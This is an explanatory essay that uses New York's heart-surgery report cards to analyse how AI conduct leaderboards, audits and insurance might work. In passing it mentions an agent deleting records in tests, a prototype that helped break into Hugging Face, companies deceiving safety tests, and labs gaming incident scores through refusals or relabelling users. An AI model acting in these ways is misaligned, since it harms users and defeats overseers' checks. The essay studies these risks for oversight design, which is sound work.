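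In a bypass operation, a surgeon uses a blood vessel from elsewhere in the body to carry blood past a blocked heart artery. New York State first released the results with numbers in place of hospitals' names, then named the hospitals the next day, according to Mount Sinai's *Cardiac surgery reporting in NY State*. The state released surgeons' figures only after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

### How risk adjustment works

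A raw death rate would penalise hospitals for accepting very sick patients. The state therefore estimates how many deaths to expect from each hospital's mix of patients, using a method set out in the New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018). Hospitals report about 40 facts about each patient, such as age and kidney failure. A statistical model based on all the state's patients converts the relevant facts into a probability of death. The department adds up these probabilities for a hospital's patients and divides by their number, which gives the expected death rate. Then it calculates

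adjusted death rate = (observed death rate / expected death rate) × statewide death rate

In 2015 the statewide rate was 1.56%. Two hospitals show how the adjustment can reverse a ranking:

| Hospital | Operations | Deaths | Observed rate | Expected rate | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maimonides Medical Center | 255 | 8 | 3.14% | 2.28% | 2.14% |
| Good Samaritan, Suffern | 108 | 2 | 1.85% | 1.10% | 2.63% |

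Maimonides lost four times as many patients as Good Samaritan, and a larger share of its patients, but its expected death rate was also about twice as high. Its observed rate was 1.38 times the expected rate, compared with 1.68 times at Good Samaritan. The department uses the same calculation for surgeons, so a surgeon who loses more patients than a colleague can still have a lower adjusted rate.

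But the order of these two hospitals means little. If one of the two patients who died at Good Samaritan had survived, its adjusted rate would have been 1.3%, well below that of Maimonides. Of the 38 hospitals that year, only University Hospital in Brooklyn differed significantly from the state as a whole. It had six deaths in 36 operations, when fewer than one was expected given its patients' condition. The figures can help identify a hospital with serious problems, but they can't reliably rank the other 37.

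### Whether the reports saved lives

The share of New York's bypass patients who died in hospital fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992. The risk-adjusted rate fell further, by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. Edward Hannan, a consultant to the state's programme, published these figures with four colleagues in 1994 and attributed much of the decline to the programme.

But death rates were also falling elsewhere. *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery* (Ghali, Ash and colleagues) found that the adjusted death rate in Massachusetts, which had no statewide reports, fell by 42% between 1990 and 1994. *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) found that, among elderly patients, deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide between 1987 and 1992. If New York had only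 matched the national decline, it would still have achieved more than half of its improvement. The reports may explain some of the rest, although the comparison begins three years before the first report appeared.

New Jersey is a better test because its programme started later. Hannan, Vaughan Sarrazin and colleagues (2003), in *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, studied five regions with public reports or similar programmes between 1994 and 1999. New Jersey was the only one that began its programme in those years, and the only one where the adjusted death rate fell significantly. This suggests that the reports helped, though one state's timing is not proof.

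The 41% drop in New York also depends on how hospitals described their patients. The adjusted rate fell much faster than the observed one, so the expected death rate must have risen by about a third in three years. Either surgeons were operating on much sicker people, or hospitals had begun to record more of their patients' illnesses. Each additional illness recorded raises the expected death rate and so lowers the hospital's adjusted rate, even if the care is no better. Some of the additional recording may have been honest, since hospitals had less reason to list every illness before the state ranked them. The health department now compares samples of the data with medical records and makes hospitals correct significant errors.

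### The patients surgeons turned away

A surgeon who refuses a very sick patient lowers the death rate among those who have surgery. If the refused patient then dies, the death doesn't appear in the report. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) looked for such deaths by studying everyone who had a heart attack, with or without surgery. Heart attacks are emergencies, so surgeons cannot choose who enters this group.

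Dranove and colleagues studied about 1.8 million heart attack patients and nearly a million bypass patients between 1987 and 1994, using records from Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. They compared changes in New York and Pennsylvania, which began publishing surgeons' results in 1992, with changes in the other states over the same years. This comparison removes any trend that all states shared. They measured how ill patients already were by the cost of their hospital care in the previous year.

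| Average hospital spending in the year before admission | 1990 | 1994 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypass patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $4,850 | $4,511 | −7.0% |
| Bypass patients, other states | $3,657 | $3,660 | +0.1% |
| Heart attack patients, New York and Pennsylvania | $3,110 | $3,373 | +8.5% |
| Heart attack patients, other states | $2,660 | $2,910 | +9.4% |

Heart attack patients became more expensive everywhere at about the same pace, but bypass patients became healthier in the two states that published results. Surgeons could not easily manipulate this measure, because it came from bills for earlier hospital stays. It casts some doubt on the New York records that showed bypass patients getting sicker. (Peterson and colleagues, however, also found that elderly patients' risk had risen by 1992.)

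The team then estimated what the reports had done to heart attack patients. It counted as sicker the 29% who had been in hospital during the year before their heart attack. The ranges reflect two assumptions about when New York's reports took effect:

| Within a year of the heart attack | Healthier patients | Sicker patients |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass surgery | Up 0.8 to 1.4 points | No clear change |
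| Angioplasty | No clear change | Down 1.5 to 1.7 points |
| Return to hospital with heart failure | Down 0.2 of a point | Up 2.1 points |
| Return to hospital with another heart attack | No clear change | Up 0.4 of a point |
| Death | No clear change | Up 0.8 of a point under one assumption, no clear change under the other |

Angioplasty, in which a doctor reopens an artery with a balloon, is the main alternative to bypass surgery. The rise in heart failure is large relative to the roughly 9% of all heart attack patients who returned to hospital with it. Patients also waited longer for treatment, and hospital spending rose by about 4%. One clear benefit of the reports was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals, where care was probably better. But Dranove and colleagues concluded that the reports left patients worse off overall, at least in the short run.

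The team also applied its method to bypass patients alone, as earlier researchers had. The reports seemed to reduce the share of these patients who died within a year by about one percentage point. The programme therefore looked like a success when the analysis covered only patients whom surgeons had accepted, but a failure when it covered everyone who might have needed surgery.

The main results held up when the team compared the two states only with Connecticut, Maryland and New Jersey, although the rise in spending was no longer statistically significant. But heart failure rose by more than angioplasty fell, so missed procedures cannot explain all the harm, even if every one led to heart failure. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays and a general reluctance to treat sick patients aggressively caused the rest, but they could not observe that reluctance directly.

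Risk adjustment was supposed to make it safe for surgeons to accept high-risk patients. It fails when a surgeon can see a risk that the model leaves out. Suppose a surgeon has 100 patients with 1.5 expected deaths and performs exactly as expected. The model gives a new patient a 10% risk of death, but the surgeon can see that the patient is frail and puts the risk at 30%. Accepting the patient adds 0.1 to the surgeon's expected deaths but an average of 0.3 to the actual deaths, which raises the surgeon's adjusted death rate by 12.5% on average. The surgeon should still operate if the patient has a 50% chance of dying without the operation.

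Many surgeons admitted to this kind of reluctance. In a 1996 survey in Pennsylvania by Schneider and Epstein, 63% of heart surgeons said the reports had made them less willing to operate on severely ill patients, and 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find a surgeon for them. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) describes a New York survey in which 66% of surgeons were less likely to perform a bypass, which counted in the public reports, than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, which did not. Some of them may have had a medical reason, however, because a torn aorta is usually fatal without surgery.

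### Evidence that hospitals improved

Peterson and colleagues found no sign that New York's elderly patients had lost access to surgery. Fewer left the state for a bypass, and those who had heart attacks became more likely to get one. Dranove and colleagues also found more operations overall, but the increase was entirely among healthier patients, so an average for all patients could easily hide worse access for the sickest.

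Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, present stronger evidence in the reports' favour. They studied how New York's hospitals changed between 1991 and 1999 after the state first identified them as significantly worse than average. In the following year, such a hospital treated about five fewer bypass patients a month, 10% fewer than usual. The drop was among healthier patients, and the hospital treated as many high-risk patients as before. Its adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.82%.

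Hospitals with a bad mark had the most to gain from avoiding sick patients, but they apparently did not avoid them. Part of their improvement was probably chance, because the earlier average included the bad year that had earned them the mark. Cutler and colleagues also compared hospitals only within New York, so they would have missed any statewide reluctance to treat sick patients. Their findings are therefore compatible with those of Dranove and colleagues, since the worst hospitals may have improved while surgeons across the state became warier of the sickest patients.

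### Who used the rankings

Few patients seem to have chosen a hospital by its death rate. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery report-card system*, by Ashish Jha and a colleague, examined New York's reports from 1989 to 2002. Patients at the top tenth of hospitals had an adjusted death rate of 1.59%, against 2.78% at the bottom tenth, MDedge reported. But hospitals and surgeons with good results did not gain a larger share of patients. The evidence is mixed, though, because a study summarised in AHRQ's *Publishing report cards about a surgeon's quality influences consumer selection of surgeons* found that report cards affected patients' choice of surgeon.

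Referring doctors made little use of the reports either. Brown, Epstein and Schneider surveyed New York's cardiologists after two decades of public reporting (*Influence of cardiac surgeon report cards on patient referral by cardiologists*, 2013). Almost all (94%) knew about the reports, but only 25% said the reports moderately or substantially influenced their referrals, and 71% had not discussed them with any patient. Delay may be one reason, since the state did not publish its 1999 results until September 2002. An AI incident score with a three-year delay would mostly cover models that had already been retired.

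Surgeons and hospitals took more notice of the reports. After one came out, 20% of the worst-ranked quarter of surgeons stopped doing bypass operations in New York, compared with 5% of the others. But 10 of the 18 departing surgeons who answered a survey said the report had not influenced them. Mark Chassin, a health policy researcher who co-wrote the 1994 study, credited the improvement to peer pressure and the health department's work with hospitals, according to *'Managed competition'* (1997). The department's advisers visited some weak hospitals and recommended outside consultants. An AI conduct score might likewise work mainly through developers' staff and regulators, even if buyers ignored it.

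*Association Between Physician Online Rating and Quality of Care* found no correlation between patients' online ratings of 590 heart surgeons in five states and the surgeons' adjusted death rates. Most of the surgeons had only a few reviews, and patients who died could not leave one. Arena's votes similarly exclude people who are later harmed by an answer.

### Gaming and caution in an AI incident score

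A laboratory that wanted a better incident score could refuse risky users or requests, restrict access to a model, or describe its users as riskier than they are. The first two can be either gaming or the caution the score was meant to produce, depending on whether they reduce the underlying risk. A heart patient still has heart disease after a surgeon refuses to operate, but a swindler who loses access to a chatbot may defraud fewer people.

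By this test, refusing to help someone build a weapon is caution, but ending every conversation in which a user mentions suicide is gaming the score. The user is still in danger, and the laboratory has only kept a possible death off its record. Connecting that user with a trained person would resemble the one clear benefit Dranove and colleagues found, which was that the sickest patients moved to teaching hospitals.

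Restrictions on access work the same way. A laboratory is being careful if it keeps an agent out of hospitals' computer systems until the agent stops deleting records in tests, but it is gaming the score if it sells the agent to those hospitals through a partner whose incidents the leaderboard does not count. Some cases will be hard to judge. Barring teenagers from a chatbot protects some of them but deprives others of a useful tool, and whether it does more good than harm depends on what they use instead.

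A laboratory that exaggerates its users' risk is always gaming the leaderboard. Suppose that a leaderboard's expected rates are 10 incidents per million ordinary sessions and 50 per million high-risk ones. A laboratory with 100 incidents in 10 million ordinary sessions has the expected number. If it relabels 5% of those sessions as high-risk, the expected number rises to 120 and its adjusted rate falls by 17%, although its model has not changed. A laboratory that had previously overlooked risky users would be right to start recording them, and the operator could not tell the two cases apart from the numbers alone. It would have to check samples of sessions, as New York checks medical records, and that requires access to the laboratory's logs.

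To detect refusals that only move harm elsewhere, an operator would ideally follow Dranove and colleagues and count harm among everyone who sought help, including people the model refused. Medicare could track heart attack patients between hospitals, but no laboratory can track a user who leaves. The operator could at least publish how often each model refuses each kind of request, so readers could see whether a low incident rate came with a high refusal rate.

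In 2006 New York also began to leave patients in cardiogenic shock, whose blood pressure is dangerously low, out of its published results, so that surgeons could accept them without worrying about their death rates. This removed only 610 of 60,820 operations between 2013 and 2015. Leivaditis and colleagues report that excluding these patients has reduced risk aversion, though other high-risk groups may still miss out on treatment. An AI leaderboard could similarly exempt services for people in crisis. It would need a definition as strict as New York's, because laboratories would have a reason to classify their worst incidents as exempt. Someone else would also have to monitor harm to the exempted users.

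Whether hospitals or individual surgeons are ranked also affects the temptation to refuse risky patients. Zhang (2011), in *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?*, argues that scoring a hospital may encourage its surgeons to share out patients more efficiently, while scoring each surgeon may encourage them to avoid risky patients. Similarly, an incident score for a whole AI company would give it a reason to send dangerous tasks to its best-protected model, while a separate score for each model would give each model's team a reason to pass those tasks to any other model, even a worse one.

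## Ways to combine conduct with capability in one ranking

Once a leaderboard operator can measure conduct, it has to decide how the result affects a model's rank. It could merge conduct and capability into one score, show them in separate columns, rank only models that meet a minimum conduct standard, or leave conduct to another body. The choice can change which model comes first even when everyone agrees on the scores.

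Take three invented models, each with scores out of 100:

| Model | Capability | Conduct | Average, 20% conduct | Average, 30% conduct | Average, 50% conduct | Geometric mean, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 40 | 80.0 | 75.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| B | 80 | 70 | 78.0 | 77.0 | 75.0 | 74.8 |
| C | 72 | 85 | 74.6 | 75.9 | 78.5 | 78.2 |

### One composite score

If conduct counts for a share *w* of a weighted average, then

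score = (1 − *w*) × capability + *w* × conduct

Model A leads when *w* is below 25%, B leads between 25% and about 35%, and C leads above that. Reasonable people could defend setting *w* at 20%, 30% or 40%, and each choice puts a different model first.

A composite makes conduct hard to ignore, because any rank people quote includes the conduct score. But a low weight gives some makers little reason to improve. When conduct counts for 20%, a point of capability is worth four points of conduct, so A's maker can stay first without improving its conduct score of 40. Perfect conduct would raise Model C only to 77.6, still below A. To catch A, C's maker would have to add about 7 points of capability. At 50%, A's maker would need 27 more points of conduct to draw level with C.

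The effective weight of conduct can also shrink without anyone changing the formula. Suppose the conduct test becomes so easy that every model's distance from a perfect score halves, which gives A 70, B 85 and C 92.5. Model A now leads until conduct counts for 40% of the average. If an operator had set the weight at 30% to put B ahead of A, A would return to first place, even though the models themselves differed as much as before. Saturated tests like those in HELM Safety would have this effect.

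The geometric mean, which is the square root of capability times conduct, penalises a very low score more heavily. It puts C first with 78.2, B second with 74.8 and A last with 60.0. Even perfect capability would raise A only to 63.2, so A can reach first place only if its conduct improves. At its current capability, it would need a conduct score just over 68. An extra point of capability raises C's score slightly more than an extra point of conduct. The formula Li and colleagues chose for Libra-Leaderboard ranks the three models in the same order.

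### Separate columns in one table

Microsoft uses separate columns in Foundry, its service for choosing and running AI models. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) introduced a safety ranking alongside those for quality, cost and throughput. A chart of safety against quality lets buyers look for the best model that meets their chosen safety threshold. Artificial Analysis also plots its two indexes against each other.

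This suits buyers with different needs. A buyer who requires a conduct score of at least 60 would choose B, and one who requires at least 80 would choose C. None of the three models is worse than another on both scores, so there is no reason to declare a winner.

But A's maker can still advertise first place for capability without mentioning conduct, and C's maker can advertise first place for conduct. B, which wins under a moderate weight, is first in neither column, so its maker has a reason to specialise in one of them. The operator also has to choose which column sorts the table by default. If it is capability, many readers will see the old ranking with an extra number beside it.

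Separate columns also need clear labels. Microsoft's safety ranking relies on HarmBench, which measures how often attacks succeed, so a lower score is better. Another Microsoft table covers knowledge that could help someone make weapons, and a higher score means the model knows more. Liu acknowledges that no single public test covers all of safety and that HarmBench covers only a limited set of harmful topics. A buyer who set a strict threshold on Microsoft's chart would be screening models for those topics alone.

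### A gate before ranking

If the operator required a conduct score of at least 50 and ranked the remaining models by capability, A would be excluded and B would come first. Any minimum above 40 and up to 70 gives the same result. Euro NCAP's minimums for each star rating work on this principle, as does FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards.

A gate prevents high capability from making up for very bad conduct. It also requires less agreement than a composite, since people who disagree about how much conduct is worth may still agree on what is unacceptable. But it gives no credit for doing better than the minimum. B's maker could let its conduct score fall by 20 points without B losing its place, and C's maker could let its score fall by 35. If A's maker raised its conduct score from 40 to just 50, A would return to the ranking in first place with the worst conduct of the three.

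A model just below the gate might also pass by luck. Suppose a model's true conduct score is 45 and the test has a standard error of 5. It would pass a gate of 50 about 16% of the time on one attempt, but about 40% of the time if its maker could run the test three times and keep the best result. An operator with a gate therefore has even more reason than Arena to limit private testing and publish every attempt.

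In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) set out a more flexible approach, in which the safeguards a model needs depend on how dangerous its abilities are. They tested four models' knowledge of chemistry relevant to weapons, then rewrote the questions as realistic requests from someone trying to build a weapon. GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the knowledge questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored lower on the knowledge questions, also complied with fewer than 15%.

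Only GPT-4o exceeded both the 60% limit for knowledge and the 20% limit for compliance. Bowen and colleagues call these limits arbitrary and use them only as an illustration. If the limit for knowledge were 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 55%, would move into the group that needs stronger protection.

A leaderboard could adapt this idea by raising the gate as capability rises. If models with capability above 85 needed a conduct score of 70, A's maker would have to raise the model's conduct score by 30 points instead of 10. This makes sense for misuse, because a more capable model can do more harm, but less sense for honesty, which users need from weak models too.

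### A separate rating by another body

An operator could also rank models by capability alone and leave conduct to another body, such as the Future of Life Institute with its AI Safety Index. Arena's text ranking would stay as it is, and the other body would grade the makers of A, B and C. That body could consider matters that do not fit in a model's row, such as OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, and a mistake in its grades would not affect the capability ranking.

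The drawback is that readers of one ranking may never look at the other. A's maker would remain first for capability and could dismiss a poor conduct rating as one organisation's opinion. If several bodies rated conduct, the maker could look for one that rated it better, as bond issuers did with credit ratings. How much it could gain depends on how much the raters disagree.

### How far raters of companies disagree

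Investors have bought environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies since the 1980s. Like a conduct score, an ESG rating combines very different things, such as pollution, safety at work and executive pay. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six raters' scores for the same 924 companies in 2014. The correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.99 for credit ratings.

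If the scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of ρ means that two raters will put a random pair of companies in opposite orders with probability

½ − arcsin(ρ)/π

An investor who switched between ESG raters whose scores have a correlation of 0.54 would see about 32% of comparisons reversed. With a correlation of 0.99, less than 5% would be reversed.

To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 categories. They then estimated how each rater turned its category scores into an overall rating, and divided the disagreement among three causes:

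| Cause | What it means | Share of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Raters assess the same thing with different indicators, such as staff turnover or lawsuits for labour practices | 56% |
| Scope | Raters include different things, such as lobbying | 38% |
| Weight | Raters give the same things different importance | 6% |

Differences in weights explain a surprisingly small share of the disagreement, given how much the raters' priorities differed. KLD gave the most weight to climate risk, product safety and pay, while Moody's ESG service gave the most to diversity, environmental policy and labour practices. But agreeing on weights would have brought their ratings only slightly closer, because the raters disagreed about how companies performed in each category. The two raters that checked whether a company's chair and chief executive were different people gave answers with a correlation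 of only 0.59, even though this should be a matter of fact.

Berg and colleagues also found a halo effect, in which a rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others. This effect explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Reviewers who grade an AI company in several domains could easily do the same. Having a different person grade each domain, without seeing the other grades, would reduce the risk.

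Weights would probably matter more in an AI ranking that balances capability against conduct. Changes of weight tend to cancel out across dozens of categories, but A, B and C have only two scores each, and the models with better conduct are less capable. Within the conduct score, how raters measure conduct could easily matter most. If another rater gave B 85 for conduct and C 70, B would rank above C under any weights, because it would be ahead on both scores.

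Splitting conduct into many narrow columns would not solve this problem. ESG raters agreed less on details than on totals. Their scores had an average correlation of 0.53 for the environment as a whole, but only 0.36 for water and 0.38 for energy. Some of their errors apparently cancelled out when the raters combined categories. A table with 20 kinds of conduct would show in more detail what the operator measured, but each column would probably be less reliable than the total.

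Disagreement also weakens the incentive to improve. A company that receives conflicting ratings cannot tell which changes investors will reward, and Berg and colleagues warn that it may invest too little in any of them. A chief executive may aim for a good mark from one rater and neglect everything else. ESG raters disagree even though investors, rather than the rated companies, pay for the ratings, so ending the issuer-pays model would not by itself make AI conduct raters agree.

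Forcing every rater to use the same method would produce agreement but not necessarily accuracy. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose standardising ESG ratings because it would lock in an imperfect measure that companies could learn to manipulate. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon recommend harmonising what companies disclose. For AI, that would mean common definitions of an incident and an agent run, with raters free to judge the data differently.

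### Levels of assurance for AI audits

Common data help only if someone can check them. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, launched AVERI, a nonprofit that argues for independent safety audits of leading AI companies, as Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reported. In the accompanying proposal, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

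| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; ordinary access to several versions of a model, and limited internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in safeguards | Already |
| AAL-2 | Months; deeper technical access, internal records and staff interviews | Careless practice; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice | Early to mid-2026 |
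| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to models and authority to examine anything | Subtle errors; undisclosed training | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous; unannounced inspections and checks of computer hardware | Deliberate deception by the company | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all developers of frontier models, meaning those no more than about a year behind the best, and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders. At AAL-1, the auditor still takes most of what a company says on trust. An AAL-2 auditor would repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the audited model is the one customers receive, which would catch a substitution like Meta's with Llama 4. The auditor would also see records of past incidents, which outsiders need to calculate an incident rate.

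An assurance level describes how confident the auditor can be, so a company could receive a very reliable finding that its safeguards are poor. A leaderboard that sorted companies by assurance level would reward them for being audited thoroughly, whatever the auditors found. The level would be more useful beside a conduct score, to show how far to trust that score. If C's conduct score of 85 came from an AAL-1 audit and closer inspection reduced it to 70, C's geometric mean would drop to 71.0 and B would overtake it.

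The proposal covers whole companies because harm can come from models that customers never use, such as the prototype that helped break into Hugging Face. In an interview, Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) also discuss auditing companies rather than models, as well as the "Volkswagen problem", the risk of deception in safety tests. Only AAL-4 is meant to rule out serious deception by a company, and the methods for it did not exist when the proposal appeared.

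Some of the proposal's backers could benefit from more auditing. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reports that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, some of it from AI companies' employees and from the AI Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures AI systems. Several contributors to the paper work for AIUC or for organisations that test models. This is a reason to treat the backers' dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4 as hopes rather than forecasts, though it does not make their argument wrong.

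Others would give private raters legal authority. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes proposals by Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball and the nonprofit Fathom, under which governments would set safety goals and license private organisations to certify developers. The essay objects that these organisations would compete for business, so developers could choose who certifies them. Brundage and colleagues try to limit this risk in their scheme with standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties and a public body that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They still consider it urgent to find ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

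### Whether conduct would spoil the ranking

A composite score that hides its parts makes a ranking harder to interpret. If a model rose two places, readers could not tell whether it had become better at coding or safer. Separate columns or a gate largely avoid this problem because they leave the capability score unchanged. Capability indexes also already combine unlike things, such as physics problems and office work, so they don't measure a single ability either.

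The dispute over values is harder to settle. People disagree about military work, for example, and a score that penalised it would impose one side's view. Operators can avoid some of this by letting readers choose the weights or sort by a single measure, as Li and colleagues do. They can also check whether a company follows its own published policy, which is part of what Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do. But this would reward companies for promising little, so operators would also need a few minimum requirements. They would still have to choose which conduct to include, and differences in scope accounted for 38% of the disagreement among ESG raters.

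Gaming would weaken any of the four designs. Rotating private tests makes gaming harder, especially if companies also agree not to keep or train on the questions, as Brundage and colleagues propose. They also suggest planting distinctive data in a test so that auditors can later detect whether a model was trained on it. Outsiders cannot check private questions for mistakes, though. Publishing each set after it is retired, as Libra-Leaderboard planned, lets them do so, but only after the set has been used.

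Changing the questions also makes old and new scores hard to compare unless the operator retests every model. Running the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost just under $5,000, according to Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026). At that price, retesting 56 models every quarter would cost about $1.1 million a year. Safety tests of smaller models may be much cheaper, but a volunteer project could still struggle to pay for them.

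### Lawsuits and lost access

A company that receives a bad conduct score might sue, as Musk did over research on hate speech. Operators can reduce this risk by letting companies correct errors before scores are published, and by publishing their evidence. Brundage and colleagues would also record the company's objections and the auditor's answers, and send unresolved disputes to arbitration. They want governments and developers to create safe harbours, which would legally protect good-faith safety research, but only by auditors who follow accepted practice. A wealthy company could still sue, and a small operator could run out of money before winning.

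A laboratory could also retaliate by denying an operator early access. The operator could still test the model once it went on public sale, but not if the laboratory offered it only to selected partners. After Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re warned that insurers cannot price a risk that nobody independent can test.

The four designs differ in how well they handle a maker that refuses access for testing. If A's maker refused and the operator left the conduct column blank, A might look better than it does with a 40. Under a gate, the operator could treat an untested model as one that had not passed, so refusing would bring no advantage. A composite would need an estimate of the missing score, which the maker would probably dispute.

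Large customers could give laboratories a commercial reason to admit auditors. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits when they buy AI, with stricter rules for uses such as health and defence. This requirement would also give laboratories more reason to seek lenient auditors, so the government would have to check the auditors too.

### Credit for disclosure and expiry of old incidents

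Operators can avoid punishing candour by reducing the penalty for disclosed incidents and letting penalties shrink over time. Suppose C's maker reports an incident that would normally take 20 points off C's conduct score. That score would fall from 85 to 65, and C's geometric mean would fall from 78.2 to 68.4, below B's 74.8. If disclosure halved the penalty, C's mean would be 73.5, and C would still lose first place. If the remaining penalty also halved every six months, C would regain first place after six months, with 75.9.

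That may be too lenient, depending on what C's maker did in the meantime. If a penalty expires with time alone, a company can wait for a bad record to disappear. An operator could instead end the penalty only when a new test shows the fault is gone. X's image restrictions of January 2026 would have failed such a test while its bot was still producing revealing pictures.

Good results should also expire. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit finding lapse automatically when its main assumptions no longer hold, for example after a major change to the model. Otherwise a company could keep a good mark for a system it has since replaced. Lapsed marks would leave gaps in the table, but gaps would mislead readers less than scores for a different product.

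### Whether buyers and insurers use the ratings

Companies would have more reason to care about conduct ratings if buyers or insurers acted on them. Microsoft put its safety rankings where customers choose models, but Liu gives no figures on how many customers use the rankings or choose differently because of them. Insurers' practice is better documented, and some already test AI systems before covering them.

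AIUC combines a safety standard called AIUC-1 with audits and insurance for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). *Insurers Struggle to Price AI Liability Coverage*, by the insurance adviser Joerg Proeve in Insurance Thought Leadership, reports that AIUC runs thousands of simulated attacks on a system before certifying it. AIUC's first public customer was ElevenLabs, which makes AI voices. Armilla, another AI insurance specialist, draws on more than 500 evaluations of AI systems. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold policies that pay out if a model's accuracy drops below an agreed level.

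These firms use tests that they run themselves or agree on with a customer, rather than public leaderboard rankings. Proeve had seen no public demonstration of how to turn a test score into an insurance price. An insurer would have to know how the score relates to the frequency of losses, how large those losses are, and whether one faulty model could cause losses for many customers at once. Most current AI insurance policies rely instead on a company's internal procedures, such as who approves a new system and whether a person supervises it.

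Proeve compares this with early insurance against cyberattacks. Applicants often said they used multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, but had not set it up properly. Insurers began to check these answers independently only after a wave of ransomware attacks in 2020 and 2021. An AI scorecard based on companies' own documents has the same weakness. Better checks require better access, which customers may resist giving because they fear that an insurer will use their data to refuse a claim. Insurers also have a reason not to look too closely, since they could be liable if they found a flaw and did not act on it.

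Many insurers would rather not cover AI risks. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes government measures to build a stronger market. AI Frontiers would go further and require AI developers to carry liability insurance. It cites IIHS as a model, since insurers that had to pay for the harm a developer caused would also want accurate ratings.

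*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani and two co-authors, 2026) proposes a mutual insurer that AI companies would own together. It would enforce safety standards, review members' incidents and share research. Each company would have a financial reason to care about the others' conduct, but the members might agree on standards that suited them all. Dattani co-founded AIUC, so he has a business interest in AI insurance.

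Insurance claims could eventually show whether conduct scores predict losses, but only once the market has many more customers than it does now. Suppose 1% of companies using well-rated models make a claim each year, compared with 2% of those using poorly rated ones. An insurer would need to track about 2,300 companies in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.
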